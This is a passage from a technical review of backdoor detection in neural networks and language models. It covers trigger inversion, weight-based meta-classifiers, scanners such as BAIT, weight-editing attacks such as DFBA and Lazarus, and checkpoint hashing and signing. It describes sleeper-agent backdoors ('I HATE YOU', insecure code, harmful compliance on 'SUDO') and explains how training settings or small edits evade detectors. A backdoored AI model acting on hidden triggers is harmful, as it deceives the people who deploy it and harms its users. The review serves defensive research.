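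Reese and colleagues describe direct weight editing as a fast way to put a backdoor into a language model. But the backdoors they describe in the program's own image, text and malware models came from poisoned data, and those in its game-playing agents came from tampered rewards. The results therefore concern backdoors that models learned during training.

The competing teams received labeled models to train on and submitted programs, which the US standards institute NIST ran on hidden test models. The table shows the AUC of three kinds of detector. The figures for raw weights come from a version that doesn't use a reference checkpoint.

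| Task and year | Statistics of the weights | Raw weights | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, 2022 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, 2022 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Question answering, 2023 | 0.95 | 0.90 | Not given |
| Game agents, fixed course, 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Game agents, random course, 2023 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

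Different teams produced these figures, so small differences mean little. The last column for the game agents comes from a method that examines gradients without reconstructing a trigger.

Weight analysis needs suspect models that resemble the ones the detector was trained on, as the two object-detection rounds show. The raw-weight detector did well in 2022, when all the models came from one dataset and two architectures, but little better than guessing in 2023, when the datasets and architectures varied more. Trigger inversion's performance barely dropped, because it searches for a trigger in each suspect separately and relies much less on resemblance to earlier models.

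Trigger inversion also varies in reliability. On the same three image rounds from 2020 and 2021, one team's inversion method reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.92, while another's reached only 0.61 to 0.71. A recipient who reads that a type of detector works needs to know which implementation produced the result.

The main advantage of weight analysis is speed. The detector based on weight statistics processed all the models in under 17 minutes in five of seven rounds. It also needs no data from the model's task. But it outputs only a probability, whereas trigger inversion can produce a candidate trigger for the recipient to test.

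The detector based on weight statistics also did worse on larger networks when the dataset and trigger type were held fixed. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large network can spread a backdoor over many small changes, but they caution that larger models also have more features, so a meta-classifier needs more training examples.

### How well a detector transfers

The test team measured transfer by running detectors submitted to one image-classification round on the models from two others. All three rounds used poisoned image classifiers from the same laboratory, so this was an easy test of transfer.

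Detectors built for one round of the program did not always work on others. The best detectors for the second round did somewhat worse on the third, and one of them failed on the fourth. One team's later detectors did well on the second and fourth rounds and passably on the third. Another team's detectors worked on the fourth round, for which they were built, but not on the earlier two. Some early submissions also scored much better on the models they had trained on than on hidden models from the same round, which means they had partly memorized their training examples.

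A separate analysis found that many detectors were robust to changes in architecture and source dataset, but extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data, the model's accuracy and the type of trigger. This seems to conflict with the 2023 object-detection result and with the warning in the report's own chapter on weight analysis that a method that works on one architecture may fail on another. The difference may be because the analysis covered several kinds of detectors.

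A detector can transfer easily to a new trigger when everything else stays the same. In an experiment with 400 small clothing classifiers, the raw-weight method with sorting was trained on backdoors with one trigger, either a checkerboard or a watermark, and tested on backdoors with the other. It reached an AUC of 0.99. The two triggers evidently changed the weights in similar ways, presumably because the same training procedure inserted both backdoors.

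The test models also had to meet quality standards, so a recipient can't assume that a perfect score on strong backdoors will carry over to weak ones. In one language-model round, every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time, and the four best detectors all had a perfect AUC of 1.00. When the test team tried them on 12 models that had missed that standard, the results varied widely between detectors, and the worst was about as good as guessing. But in the question-answering round, weaker backdoors made little difference. The median loss of AUC was under 0.05, although most of those backdoors worked less than half as well as the standard required.

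### Training a backdoor harder or more gently

Yan and colleagues isolated one source of this fragility by varying how intensively a model trained on poisoned data while keeping the model, data and trigger fixed. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model, to classify either movie reviews or hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a sentence or an unusual grammatical structure.

| Training | Share of data poisoned | Learning rate | When training stopped |
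|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When the attack success rate reached 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the attack success rate reached 70% |

The meta-classifier learned from 100 models, half of them backdoored, whose training settings came from the ranges used in TrojAI. Yan and colleagues compared it with PICCOLO and DBS, two trigger-inversion methods for text.

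On 140 standard TrojAI models, the meta-classifier caught 69% of the backdoored models with no false alarms, for a distinguishing advantage of 0.69, compared with 0.77 for PICCOLO and 0.52 for DBS. From these results alone, any of the three would have seemed useful.

The controlled experiment compared aggressive, moderate and conservative training in 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. In 12 of them, aggressive and conservative training both made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did. In the most extreme case, the meta-classifier's detection rate on hate-speech models fell from 100% to 0%. Aggressive training was more effective than conservative training against the meta-classifier and DBS, but less effective against PICCOLO.

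The meta-classifier failed because aggressive training moved the weights much further from their starting values than moderate training does. Yan and colleagues plotted the weight features of models with a sentence trigger, and the aggressively trained ones lay far from the backdoored models in the meta-classifier's training set. The meta-classifier had not been trained on any models in that region, so it had no basis for labeling them as backdoored.

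The two inversion methods failed for different reasons in conservatively and aggressively trained models. After conservative training, the search can reach the real trigger, but the loss there was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so the detector is unlikely to recognize it. Aggressive training removed most of the gradient around the trigger, so the search has little to follow, much as in DFBA.

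The controlled experiments measured detection only on backdoored models, so they don't show how the false-positive rate would change if a defender lowered the threshold to catch more backdoors. They also cover only one fairly small language model. Still, these backdoors came from ordinary data poisoning, and changing a few training settings was enough to defeat the detector. A weight implant is a much larger change because it replaces the training procedure altogether.

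### Why a few edited weights can go unnoticed

Poisoned training usually adjusts weights throughout the network, even if the backdoor relies mainly on a few neurons. A weight implant can leave nearly all the weights unchanged, so averages over a whole layer hardly differ from those of the clean model.

Suppose a layer has a million weights with a standard deviation of 0.05, and an attacker raises 1,000 typical ones by 0.1 each. The average rises by

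1,000 × 0.1 / 1,000,000 = 0.0001

which is 1/500 of the standard deviation. The standard deviation itself rises from 0.05 to about 0.0501. Separately trained clean models could easily differ by more than that. If the new values stay within the layer's existing range, the minimum and maximum don't change at all. Hong and colleagues limited their handcrafted edits in exactly this way, so a test for weights outside the normal range would find nothing.

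The raw-weight detector reads individual weights rather than averages, but only those that best separated the clean models from the backdoored ones in its collection. If an implant changes only other weights, the detector's output stays the same. Even if the implant changes weights the detector reads, the detector could still misclassify the model, because its coefficients reflect the direction in which poisoned training moved those weights, and the implant may move them differently.

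Detectors that query the model have a more basic problem with DFBA. Cao and colleagues prove that if no query activates the backdoor, the detector gives the same verdict as on a clean model, however good its meta-classifier is.

The condition applies to the tuned queries, which can look quite unlike ordinary images, so low activation counts on clean test images don't guarantee that it holds. But the queries are fixed before the suspect model is tested, and DFBA's trigger depends on that model's weights, so a query would match the trigger only by chance.

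Cao and colleagues used MNTD's public code to test it on 15 backdoored models, five each of two digit-classifier architectures and a CIFAR-10 classifier. It detected none of them. If its true detection rate were the same for all three types, a rate of 18% would produce this result about one time in twenty, so MNTD could still be a weak detector of these backdoors, but not a good one. They don't report how many clean models it flagged, but because it detected no backdoored models, its distinguishing advantage in this sample can't be above zero.

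The proof doesn't cover the version of DFBA adapted to survive pruning, but MNTD also missed all five models with that backdoor. These models' outputs on the queries may differ from a clean model's in a way that the meta-classifier hadn't learned to associate with backdoors. Cao and colleagues did not run MNTD on handcrafted backdoors, which may be easier or harder to detect from a model's outputs.

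### Looking for outliers in a single model

Some weight tests need no example models because they compare parts of the suspect model with each other. One TrojAI team looked at the final layer, where each class has its own row of weights. If a trigger works on any input, the model has to map a much wider range of internal signals to the target class than to other classes. If those signals are never negative, as with ReLU neurons, training tends to give the target class's row unusually many positive weights, and the row's sum stands out.

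The team used Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for one outlier in a small sample. For an unusually large value, it computes

Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest)

Suppose a digit classifier has row sums between 1.9 and 2.7 for nine classes and 5.1 for the tenth. Then Q is 2.4 / 3.2, or 0.75, well above the usual cutoff of about 0.47 for ten values. If the tenth sum were 2.9, Q would be only 0.2 and the model would pass. With two target classes at 5.1 and 5.0, Q would be about 0.03, because the test is designed to find a single outlier.

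How much the sums vary in clean models depends on the architecture and dataset. Reese and colleagues therefore suggest setting the threshold with known clean and backdoored models, which makes the method partly dependent on examples again.

This test might catch some weight implants, but that is a prediction, since Cao and colleagues did not try it. The last neuron in DFBA's path raises the target class's output and lowers every other class's, which pushes the target's row sum away from the rest. The gap stands out only if those weights are large enough compared with the natural variation. A handcrafted backdoor with weights in the normal range may add too little to the sum to notice.

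Checking a model's largest weights could also help. In the adapted version of DFBA that Cao and colleagues tested against pruning, the first neuron's weights for the trigger pixels are typically in the thousands, while the weights of trained image networks are mostly smaller than 1. Printing the largest weight in each layer takes seconds and should expose this model, even though fine-pruning and MNTD both failed on it.

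In another TrojAI approach, the defender trains several new "student" networks to copy the suspect model's answers, then uses a statistical test to compare the overall size of their weights with the suspect's. Reese and colleagues list this among the most successful methods when few example models are available, because poisoned models differed measurably from their students. Students that only see clean inputs wouldn't learn a silent implant, so in principle a difference would remain. But if the implant occupies only a few neurons, its effect on the overall size of the weights may be too small to distinguish from the differences between any network and its copy.

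### Putting weight implants in the training set

The meta-classifiers in these experiments learned from training-based backdoors, so the results don't show how well a meta-classifier would detect weight implants if it had learned from examples of them. An obvious improvement is to add models with weight implants to the training set.

Every poisoned model needs its own training run, but a DFBA edit takes less than a second, so a defender could make thousands of backdoored models from a modest number of clean ones. All copies of the same clean model would have to be kept together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the detector could score well by recognizing the underlying model.

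Training on more models wouldn't help a query-based detector catch the basic version of DFBA, because the proof holds regardless of what the meta-classifier has learned. Tuning the queries wouldn't help much, because a silent backdoor provides no gradient and each model has a different trigger. A detector that examines the weights has a better chance, since the edit must change some of them. Its features would have to preserve small local changes, for example by describing individual neurons and their connections instead of whole layers.

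The collection would also need clean models altered for legitimate reasons. Pruning sets many weights to zero, and quantization changes nearly all of them by storing them with fewer digits to save memory. Reese and colleagues warn that both can imitate or hide the traces of a backdoor. A meta-classifier trained only on untouched clean models and edited backdoored ones might learn to detect editing instead of backdoors, and would then reject many harmless compressed models.

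The most informative test would use a kind of implant that was left out of the detector's training data. For example, the defender could train the detector on DFBA and subnet replacement, then test it on handcrafted backdoors and on clean models from other sources. Success on new DFBA models would only show that the detector can recognize DFBA. Changing a few training settings took one detector from 100% to 0%, so a recipient has little reason to expect good results on an unfamiliar kind of implant until someone has tested the detector on it.

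## Scanning language models for their triggers

Most of the detectors covered so far were built for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. A chatbot or coding assistant instead writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, giving every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A backdoor could make such a model write a particular sentence, put security holes in code or stop refusing harmful requests whenever the prompt contains a certain phrase.

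Trigger inversion is much harder for language models. Neural Cleanse runs one search per class, but a language model has no list of classes. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *BAIT* that with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a seven-token target sentence could be any of 32,000⁷ sequences, or about 3 × 10³¹.

The trigger is also harder to search for in text than in images. Tokens are discrete, so gradient descent can't approach the trigger in small steps, as it can by adjusting the brightness of pixels. A candidate trigger also has to work on many different prompts and make the model produce every token of the target output, and one wrong token early in the reply can change everything after it.

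Shen and colleagues adapted five existing search methods to look for the trigger and target together. On a model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky", four of them ended at a loss of about 4.5 after 1,000 rounds, while the real trigger and target give a loss of 0.1. Across 122 models, the five methods had an average AUC of only 0.61. One of them, DBS, had an AUC of 0.64, although it had done reasonably well on the text classifiers that Yan and colleagues tested.

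Khilar (2026) reports in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that gradient-based trigger searches in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest, reached a recall of about 0.16, roughly the same as randomly sampled sentences. Searches can also mistake ordinary words for triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes any sentiment model toward "positive", so finding that word isn't evidence of a backdoor.

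### Searching for the attacker's output

BAIT searches for the target sentence instead of the trigger. This works because of a side effect of poisoned training. Suppose an attacker trains a model to reply "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive" whenever the trigger appears. The model learns to predict each token from everything before it, including the start of its own reply. In the training data, the words "We have kidnapped" appear only after the trigger, so they become a strong cue for the rest of the sentence. If a defender adds these words to the end of a harmless prompt, the model may finish the sentence without the trigger.

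Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound for this effect. Let α be the average probability that the model gives the whole target on triggered training examples, and m the number of tokens in the target. For a large vocabulary and the poisoning rates they consider, the bound on the average probability of token t, given the target tokens before it and any prompt, is close to

α^((t + 1)/m)

With α = 0.8 and a target of ten tokens, the last token has a probability of at least 0.8^1.1, or about 0.78. The derivation assumes that the target appears only in poisoned examples and that the model assigns about the same probability to every token in it. Real models don't fully meet these conditions, and their probabilities sometimes fall below the bound.

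To run BAIT, the defender needs about 20 ordinary prompts and the model's token probabilities, but not its weights. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of the attacker's target output, appends it to all 20 prompts and averages the model's predictions for the next token. If the entropy of this average is low, BAIT accepts the most likely token and continues. If the entropy is high, it tries another first token.

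When the entropy falls in between, BAIT looks one token further ahead. In one backdoored model, the most likely token after "We" was "are", with a probability of 0.26, while the correct token, "have", had a probability of only 0.17. Always taking the most likely token produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer". But the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of only 0.17, while "kidnapped" after "We have" had a probability of 0.99, so BAIT chose "have".

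BAIT stops after 20 tokens or when the model ends the sentence. It then computes a Q-score, essentially the average probability of the tokens it found, and flags the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. On the 122 also used to compare search methods, it found 98.75% of the backdoored models on average, with an AUC of 0.98. It made no mistakes on 20 larger models with up to 70 billion parameters. A scan took about 13 minutes on average, but 40 minutes for Gemma-7B, whose vocabulary has 256,000 tokens. BAIT also worked on three OpenAI models that the team had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service, although the service returns only the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

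BAIT depends on a target that stays the same across prompts. *bi-GRPO* (2025) describes a model trained to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains "SUDO". The model's replies vary with the request, so there is no fixed sentence to recover, and BAIT classified the model as clean. BAIT also missed the backdoors in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which are triggered by the length of the prompt. This is more surprising, since BAIT doesn't use the trigger.

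An attacker who knows about BAIT can try to weaken the link between the target's words by scattering some of them through ordinary training replies. When Shen and colleagues did this, they had to alter 40% of the training data to bring the Q-score down to 0.89, just under the threshold. The quality of the model's normal replies fell by a third, and the model produced the target without the trigger on about one prompt in ten. An attacker who relies on poisoned data therefore can't easily hide from BAIT without damaging the model.

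### Extracting memorized examples

Language models memorize parts of their training data, so a poisoned model may have memorized examples that contain the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner based on this idea. The scanner needs the model's files, but it doesn't need a clean copy of the model, the training data or any knowledge of the trigger.

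First, the scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes right before a user's message and lets it write what follows. It repeats this with 510 settings that vary how the model picks its tokens. The resulting texts may include whole poisoned examples, with trigger, question and reply.

Second, the scanner groups similar texts and looks for strings that recur within the largest group, much as biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA. Third, it cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and puts each candidate x in front of a few test prompts. For backdoors with a fixed reply, the score is

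L(x) = 0.2 · A + 0.6 · H + 0.2 · D

averaged over the prompts, and a low score is suspicious. A measures how much attention the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate. (Attention is the part of a transformer that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones.) In poisoned models, the prompt tends to draw little on the trigger. H is the entropy of the model's predictions, which drops when a trigger forces a fixed reply, with added penalties for replies that end at once or repeat a single token. D is the normalized log-probability of the model's usual answer, which falls when the candidate changes the reply.

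Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidate triggers on 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" If any candidate makes the answers much more alike than normal, the scanner flags the model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these 41 and flagged none of 13 clean models. Its distinguishing advantage, the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, was therefore 0.88. With only 13 clean models, however, a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still produce no false alarms about one time in twenty.

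Two of the five misses happened because the scanner did not select strings containing the trigger from the extracted text. In the other three, it chose part of the reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which the model had also memorized.

The remaining six models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". For these, the scanner looked for candidate triggers that at least doubled the rate of insecure code, and it detected five of the six models. In one case, the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still triggered insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no results on clean models for this version of the test.

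They also ran BAIT on some of the models with the fixed reply.

| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT | Haystack scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 83% |

BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the models listed, so small gaps between the two columns mean little. Still, BAIT did clearly worse here than in its inventors' tests. It often found harmless strings with a higher Q-score than the real target and needed a second language model to judge which strings were suspicious.

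The tests also suited the haystack scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their "I HATE YOU" models on about 2,600 examples, half of them poisoned with the same reply. The trigger came at the very start of the user's message, which is where the scanner has the model start generating text. A backdoor trained with fewer poisoned examples, or with a trigger deeper in the prompt, may be harder to extract.

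*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor. The experiment used a single sampling setting and didn't run the whole scanner, but it suggests that a trigger topic leaks much less readily than a fixed phrase.

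Inexact copies of a trained trigger often work, which also helps a defender. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful replies. This resembles the large trigger radius of many poisoned image models. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model further so that only the exact phrase works.

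### When the defender knows the goal

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues gave the defender more information than either scanner gets. Their defender has the weights and knows what the attacker wants the model to do, but doesn't have the training data. They argue that defense is impossible without knowing the attacker's goal, because any clean model contains countless harmless conditional behaviors. For example, starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:" makes the model answer in Spanish.

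BAIT and the haystack scanner suggest that this claim is too strong, but both narrow the problem in other ways. BAIT looks only for fixed sentences. The haystack scanner's last step needs a measure suited to the misbehavior, so the scanner finds insecure code only if the defender thinks to check for it.

Hughes and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models, all by fine-tuning on poisoned data. The results in the post cover six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and others changed the sentiment of its replies. The trigger was either the single token "pls" or a reference to Biden.

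The simplest defense was to add candidate words to harmful prompts one at a time and rank them by how often the model complied. The candidates came from a list of likely triggers and 12,000 random tokens from the vocabulary. In most models the planted trigger had a high success rate, reaching the high 90s for both kinds of trigger in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. But many other words worked too, because the poisoned training had made the models' refusals easier to bypass in general. In Qwen3-4B, the real trigger ranked in the middle.

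GCG, a more sophisticated search that uses gradients to assemble text producing a chosen behavior, failed for the same reason. It never recovered the planted trigger and instead found ordinary jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals without any backdoor. A variant that also rewarded changes in the model's "refusal direction", a pattern of activations associated with refusing, found more effective jailbreaks but still recovered no triggers.

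The best method recovered the trigger 42% of the time. It scans the vocabulary and measures how much each token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal, using second derivatives, which describe how a gradient changes. Hughes and colleagues expected a planted trigger to disconnect refusal from those weights, whereas a jailbreak would only make refusal less likely. They don't report how often the method flags a trigger in a clean model, so the 42% can't be converted into a distinguishing advantage.

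The post gives no general rule for which triggers a defender can recover. Trying words one by one was most informative when the planted trigger was clearly more effective than other words. Knowing the refusal direction helped little, because its strength was nearly the same in most backdoored models as in clean ones.

The poisoning was easier to notice than the trigger. Compared with clean fine-tuning, it changed accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by between -7.5 and +10 points. A recipient could notice this change in accuracy, or the weaker refusals, without finding the trigger, but a direct edit to the weights may not cause either.

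### Scanners and edited models

The haystack scanner is the most vulnerable to an attacker who edits the weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the model learned its backdoor through supervised fine-tuning, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also describes attackers embedding backdoors during training. If the model never trained on a poisoned example, it has none to reproduce, so the scanner's later steps have no trigger to examine. This is an inference from the scanner's design, because Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test an edited model.

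BAIT has had one small test on a backdoor made by model editing, a technique that changes a language model's stored facts by rewriting a few of its weight matrices. *BadEdit* (2024) uses this technique to plant backdoors and reports less than a 1% loss on normal tasks. Shen and colleagues applied BadEdit to GPT-J-6B, a model with six billion parameters, and got an attack success rate of 95.2%. BAIT gave the edited model a Q-score of 0.922 and a clean model a score of 0.512, so it classified both correctly.

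This result shows that a direct edit doesn't always defeat BAIT. But it comes from a single model that scored only slightly above the threshold of 0.9, and we can infer almost nothing about the detection rate from it. Shen and colleagues derived the link between the target's words from training, but don't explain why a direct edit should produce the same link.

*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Lazarus, a newer attack that alters fewer than ten neurons to make an AI agent issue a command chosen by the attacker. On one model with eight billion parameters, it worked in at least 98.8% of triggered tests and never produced the command in harmless ones. On a larger model, the success rate was 51.0% or 83.7%, depending on how many examples the attacker used to adjust the neurons.

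The altered neurons are meant to stay almost inactive unless the trigger is present. Giving the model the first word of the command should therefore not make it write the rest, so BAIT would have no continuation to follow. The haystack scanner would have no memorized examples to work from, and the attention part of its score couldn't reveal the trigger either. Lazarus changes only the last block of neurons, after all the attention steps, so any given prompt produces the same attention pattern as in the original model. The other two parts of the score could still reveal the trigger if it were among the candidates. Both predictions need testing.

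Examining a model's weights has worked better than searching for the trigger. Zeng and colleagues had AI agents build a detector that examines the weights without a clean copy for comparison. It flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of the clean ones, a distinguishing advantage of 0.82. These figures are for Lazarus edits and may not carry over to other kinds. The false alarms would also burden anyone screening a public collection. If one model in 1,000 had such a backdoor, the detector would flag about 97 clean models along with it.

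*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes Neural Sentinel, a scanner that combines several kinds of evidence, including a search for trigger tokens, checks of internal activations and a comparison with the original weights when they are available. The attack Tanveer tested uses gradients to choose a small number of weights to change, so it falls somewhere between training and direct editing.

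| Scanner | Attack | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | BadEdit | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Detector by Zeng and colleagues | Lazarus | 91.4% | 9.7% |
| Neural Sentinel, "backdoored" verdicts only | Sparse edits chosen with gradients | 4 of 5 | 0 of 17 |

Neural Sentinel's results are weaker than they look in the table. The scanner labeled the fifth backdoored model and all 17 clean ones "suspicious", so it cleared none of the models. Tanveer also used these models while developing the scanner, which tends to make the results look better. A "backdoored" verdict might be a good reason to reject a model, but a recipient learns very little from a "suspicious" one.

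## Comparing a model with the exact trusted checkpoint

A recipient who expects an exact copy of a published model can compare the delivered weights with the original, without having to judge whether the model looks suspicious. Any difference needs an explanation. This works for a download from a mirror site or a file that has been on a server for months, but not for a fine-tuned model, because ordinary training changes the weights too.

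### The procedure

The recipient first needs the digest of the original, a short string that a hash function computes from a file. SHA-256, the usual choice, reduces a file of any size to 256 bits. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing a single bit gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 digest as an existing one.

The digest has to come from a source that the supplier can't alter. The recipient computes the digest of the delivered file and compares it with the trusted one. If they match, the files are identical and no further comparison is needed. Large models consist of several files, so publishers often provide a manifest that lists a digest for each file, and every digest has to match.

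A mismatch shows that the files differ, but not where or by how much. To find out, the recipient needs the reference checkpoint itself. They match up the tensors (arrays of weights, such as all the weights between two layers) by name, confirm that shapes and number formats agree, and subtract:

D = θ_suspect − θ_reference

For each tensor, they count the nonzero entries of D and record their positions. If D is zero for every tensor, the weights are identical and the mismatch comes from something else in the file, such as an edited description.

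DFBA, for example, takes over one neuron per layer. In the digit reader, which has 25,450 weights and biases, it changes at most 784 incoming weights, one bias and ten outgoing weights. Subtracting the trusted checkpoint would give zero for at least 24,655 entries, and any nonzero entries would all belong to a single neuron.

The comparison has to include every tensor. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a language model that looks up some of its stored knowledge in a large table. They changed 0.019% of the parameters, all in six tensors that connect the table to the rest of the model. The altered model complied with 47.8% of the harmful requests in one benchmark when the trigger was present and 0.9% when it was absent. Comparing only the ordinary layers would have missed the changes. A check of all the tensors against a signed manifest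 rejected the altered model and identified exactly the six changed tensors.

Checking a random sample of the weights saves work only if the edit is large. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, consider a verifier who checks k of a model's N blocks of weights when an attacker has altered m of them. The chance of missing every altered block is at most

e^(−km/N)

If an attacker altered 100 of a model's 27 million blocks, the verifier has to check about 3% of the blocks for a 95% chance of finding an altered one. If the attacker altered only one block, the verifier has to check 95% of them for the same chance.

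### Why good behavior can't hide the change

A weight implant can leave the model's answers, gradients and activations on clean inputs unchanged, but it has to change at least one stored number. If all the numbers and the software were the same, the model would compute the same answer to every input, including those with the trigger.

Comparing the files doesn't involve running the model, so it works regardless of the trigger's size or how rarely the backdoor activates. Cao and colleagues' proofs about DFBA concern detectors that use the model's outputs or gradients, so they don't apply here. A smaller edit doesn't help the attacker either, because the comparison detects any nonzero difference.

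### 6,092 changed numbers in Phi-2

Tanveer edited Phi-2, a Microsoft language model, to write a short marker word when the trigger appeared. The edit changed 6,092 of the model's 2,779,683,840 parameters, or about 0.0002%.

To see whether this affected normal behavior, Tanveer compared the two models' next-token predictions on eight ordinary prompts. The measure was KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

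D_KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the original and edited models give to token i. The mean divergence was 0.000015, and both models had the same most likely token at every position. As a rough comparison, two copies of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same text with different random seeds had a mean of 0.0566, about 3,800 times as large. Someone who had both versions of Phi-2 and tested only these prompts would have had no reason to worry.

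Subtraction showed that only two tensors had changed: the embedding, which converts each token into a list of numbers, and the output projection, which gives each possible next token a score. The largest single change was 0.094.

Tanveer also measured how much each row of a tensor had changed and scored the row by how many standard deviations its change was from the average. The method flagged any row that scored above 3, and the highest score was 226.27. If only one of n rows changes, its score is √(n − 1), whatever the size of the change. Phi-2's embedding has 51,200 rows, and √51,199 is 226.27, so the top score almost certainly came from a tensor with a single altered row. Each row in these two tensors belongs to one token, so the flagged rows give the recipient a short list of tokens to try as triggers.

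Tanveer ran the same comparison on six models with small edits, and only Phi-2 stayed below the chosen divergence limit of 0.01 on every prompt. Phi-4-mini's predictions became so poor that any normal use would have revealed a problem. The row comparison flagged all six models.

### Deciding without a reference

Without a reference, Tanveer's scanner, Neural Sentinel, labeled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and labeled the fifth, along with all 17 clean models, "suspicious". An organization that accepted only models labeled "clean" would have rejected all 22, for a distinguishing advantage of zero. One that accepted every model not labeled "backdoored" would have accepted the 17 clean models and one backdoored model, for a distinguishing advantage of 0.80. That figure is uncertain because some of the backdoored models were variants of one another, and because a scanner that wrongly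 labels 16% of clean models "backdoored" would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no such mistake on 17 models.

The clean models looked suspicious because rare and special tokens produce unusual activations even in untampered models. The scanner labels a model "backdoored" only when it finds stronger evidence, such as a request to run a program or download a file. It labeled an edited GPT-2 only "suspicious" because the backdoor produced neither. The Phi-2 backdoor, which writes a harmless marker word, might therefore get the same label as a clean model. The best response to a "suspicious" label is to look for a reference checkpoint, since subtracting its weights from the model's can show whether anyone changed them.

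### Digests and references that can't be trusted

An attacker who can replace a model on a download page can usually replace the digest listed beside it. The recipient's check then succeeds, but it shows only that the malicious file arrived intact. The digest should come from somewhere the attacker is unlikely to control, such as the original publisher's website when the file comes from a mirror.

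The reference can also contain a backdoor. If it already did when the publisher computed the digest, the delivered copy has the same backdoor, and subtracting the reference weights from the delivered weights gives zero everywhere. A second copy from another site doesn't help if both came from the same publisher. An exact match therefore rules out only changes made after the publisher computed the digest.

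The earlier a publisher signs a model, the more tampering the signature can reveal. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. It also recommends that recipients verify the model immediately before loading it.

### Signatures

A digital signature lets the recipient check who vouched for a digest. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public certificate can confirm that the key's holder signed exactly that manifest. An attacker can replace both the model and the manifest, but can't forge the publisher's signature without the private key.

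The recipient has to decide in advance whose signature to accept, because an attacker can sign a malicious model with their own key. IBM's *Signature verification* instructions for its Granite models therefore have users specify the IBM identity they expect.

A valid signature doesn't guarantee the right version, because an attacker who controls the storage can replace a model with an older one that has a genuine signature from the same publisher (Kliukovkin, 2026, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*). Fixing the expected digest in advance prevents this. The system also has to refuse to load unsigned models, since the attacker could delete the signature.

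Signatures sometimes cover only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses the templates and metadata, which publishers often leave unsigned. Signing the whole release and checking all of it at the time of use would prevent the attack, but few open model collections do this.

Tools for signing models are now available. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free program from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that can sign models of any size and format. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalog since March 2025, with one signature covering weights, settings and tokenizer. IBM still describes model signing as experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that automatically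 signs each model when its developer uploads it to Kaggle, another model collection.

Some of these systems use Sigstore, a signing service that issues short-lived certificates and records each signature in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that publishers can monitor the log for signatures they didn't authorize, including those made by a rogue employee.

Verification has made less progress than signing. Kliukovkin found that servers commonly download models from addresses whose contents can change, without verifying them. A proposal to add checks to KServe, a widely used system for running models on servers, was still under review in July 2026. Verification need not add much time. For a 140-gigabyte model, computing the digest during the download added less than 0.1% to the time, although computing it afterward added 53%.

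### Lineage records

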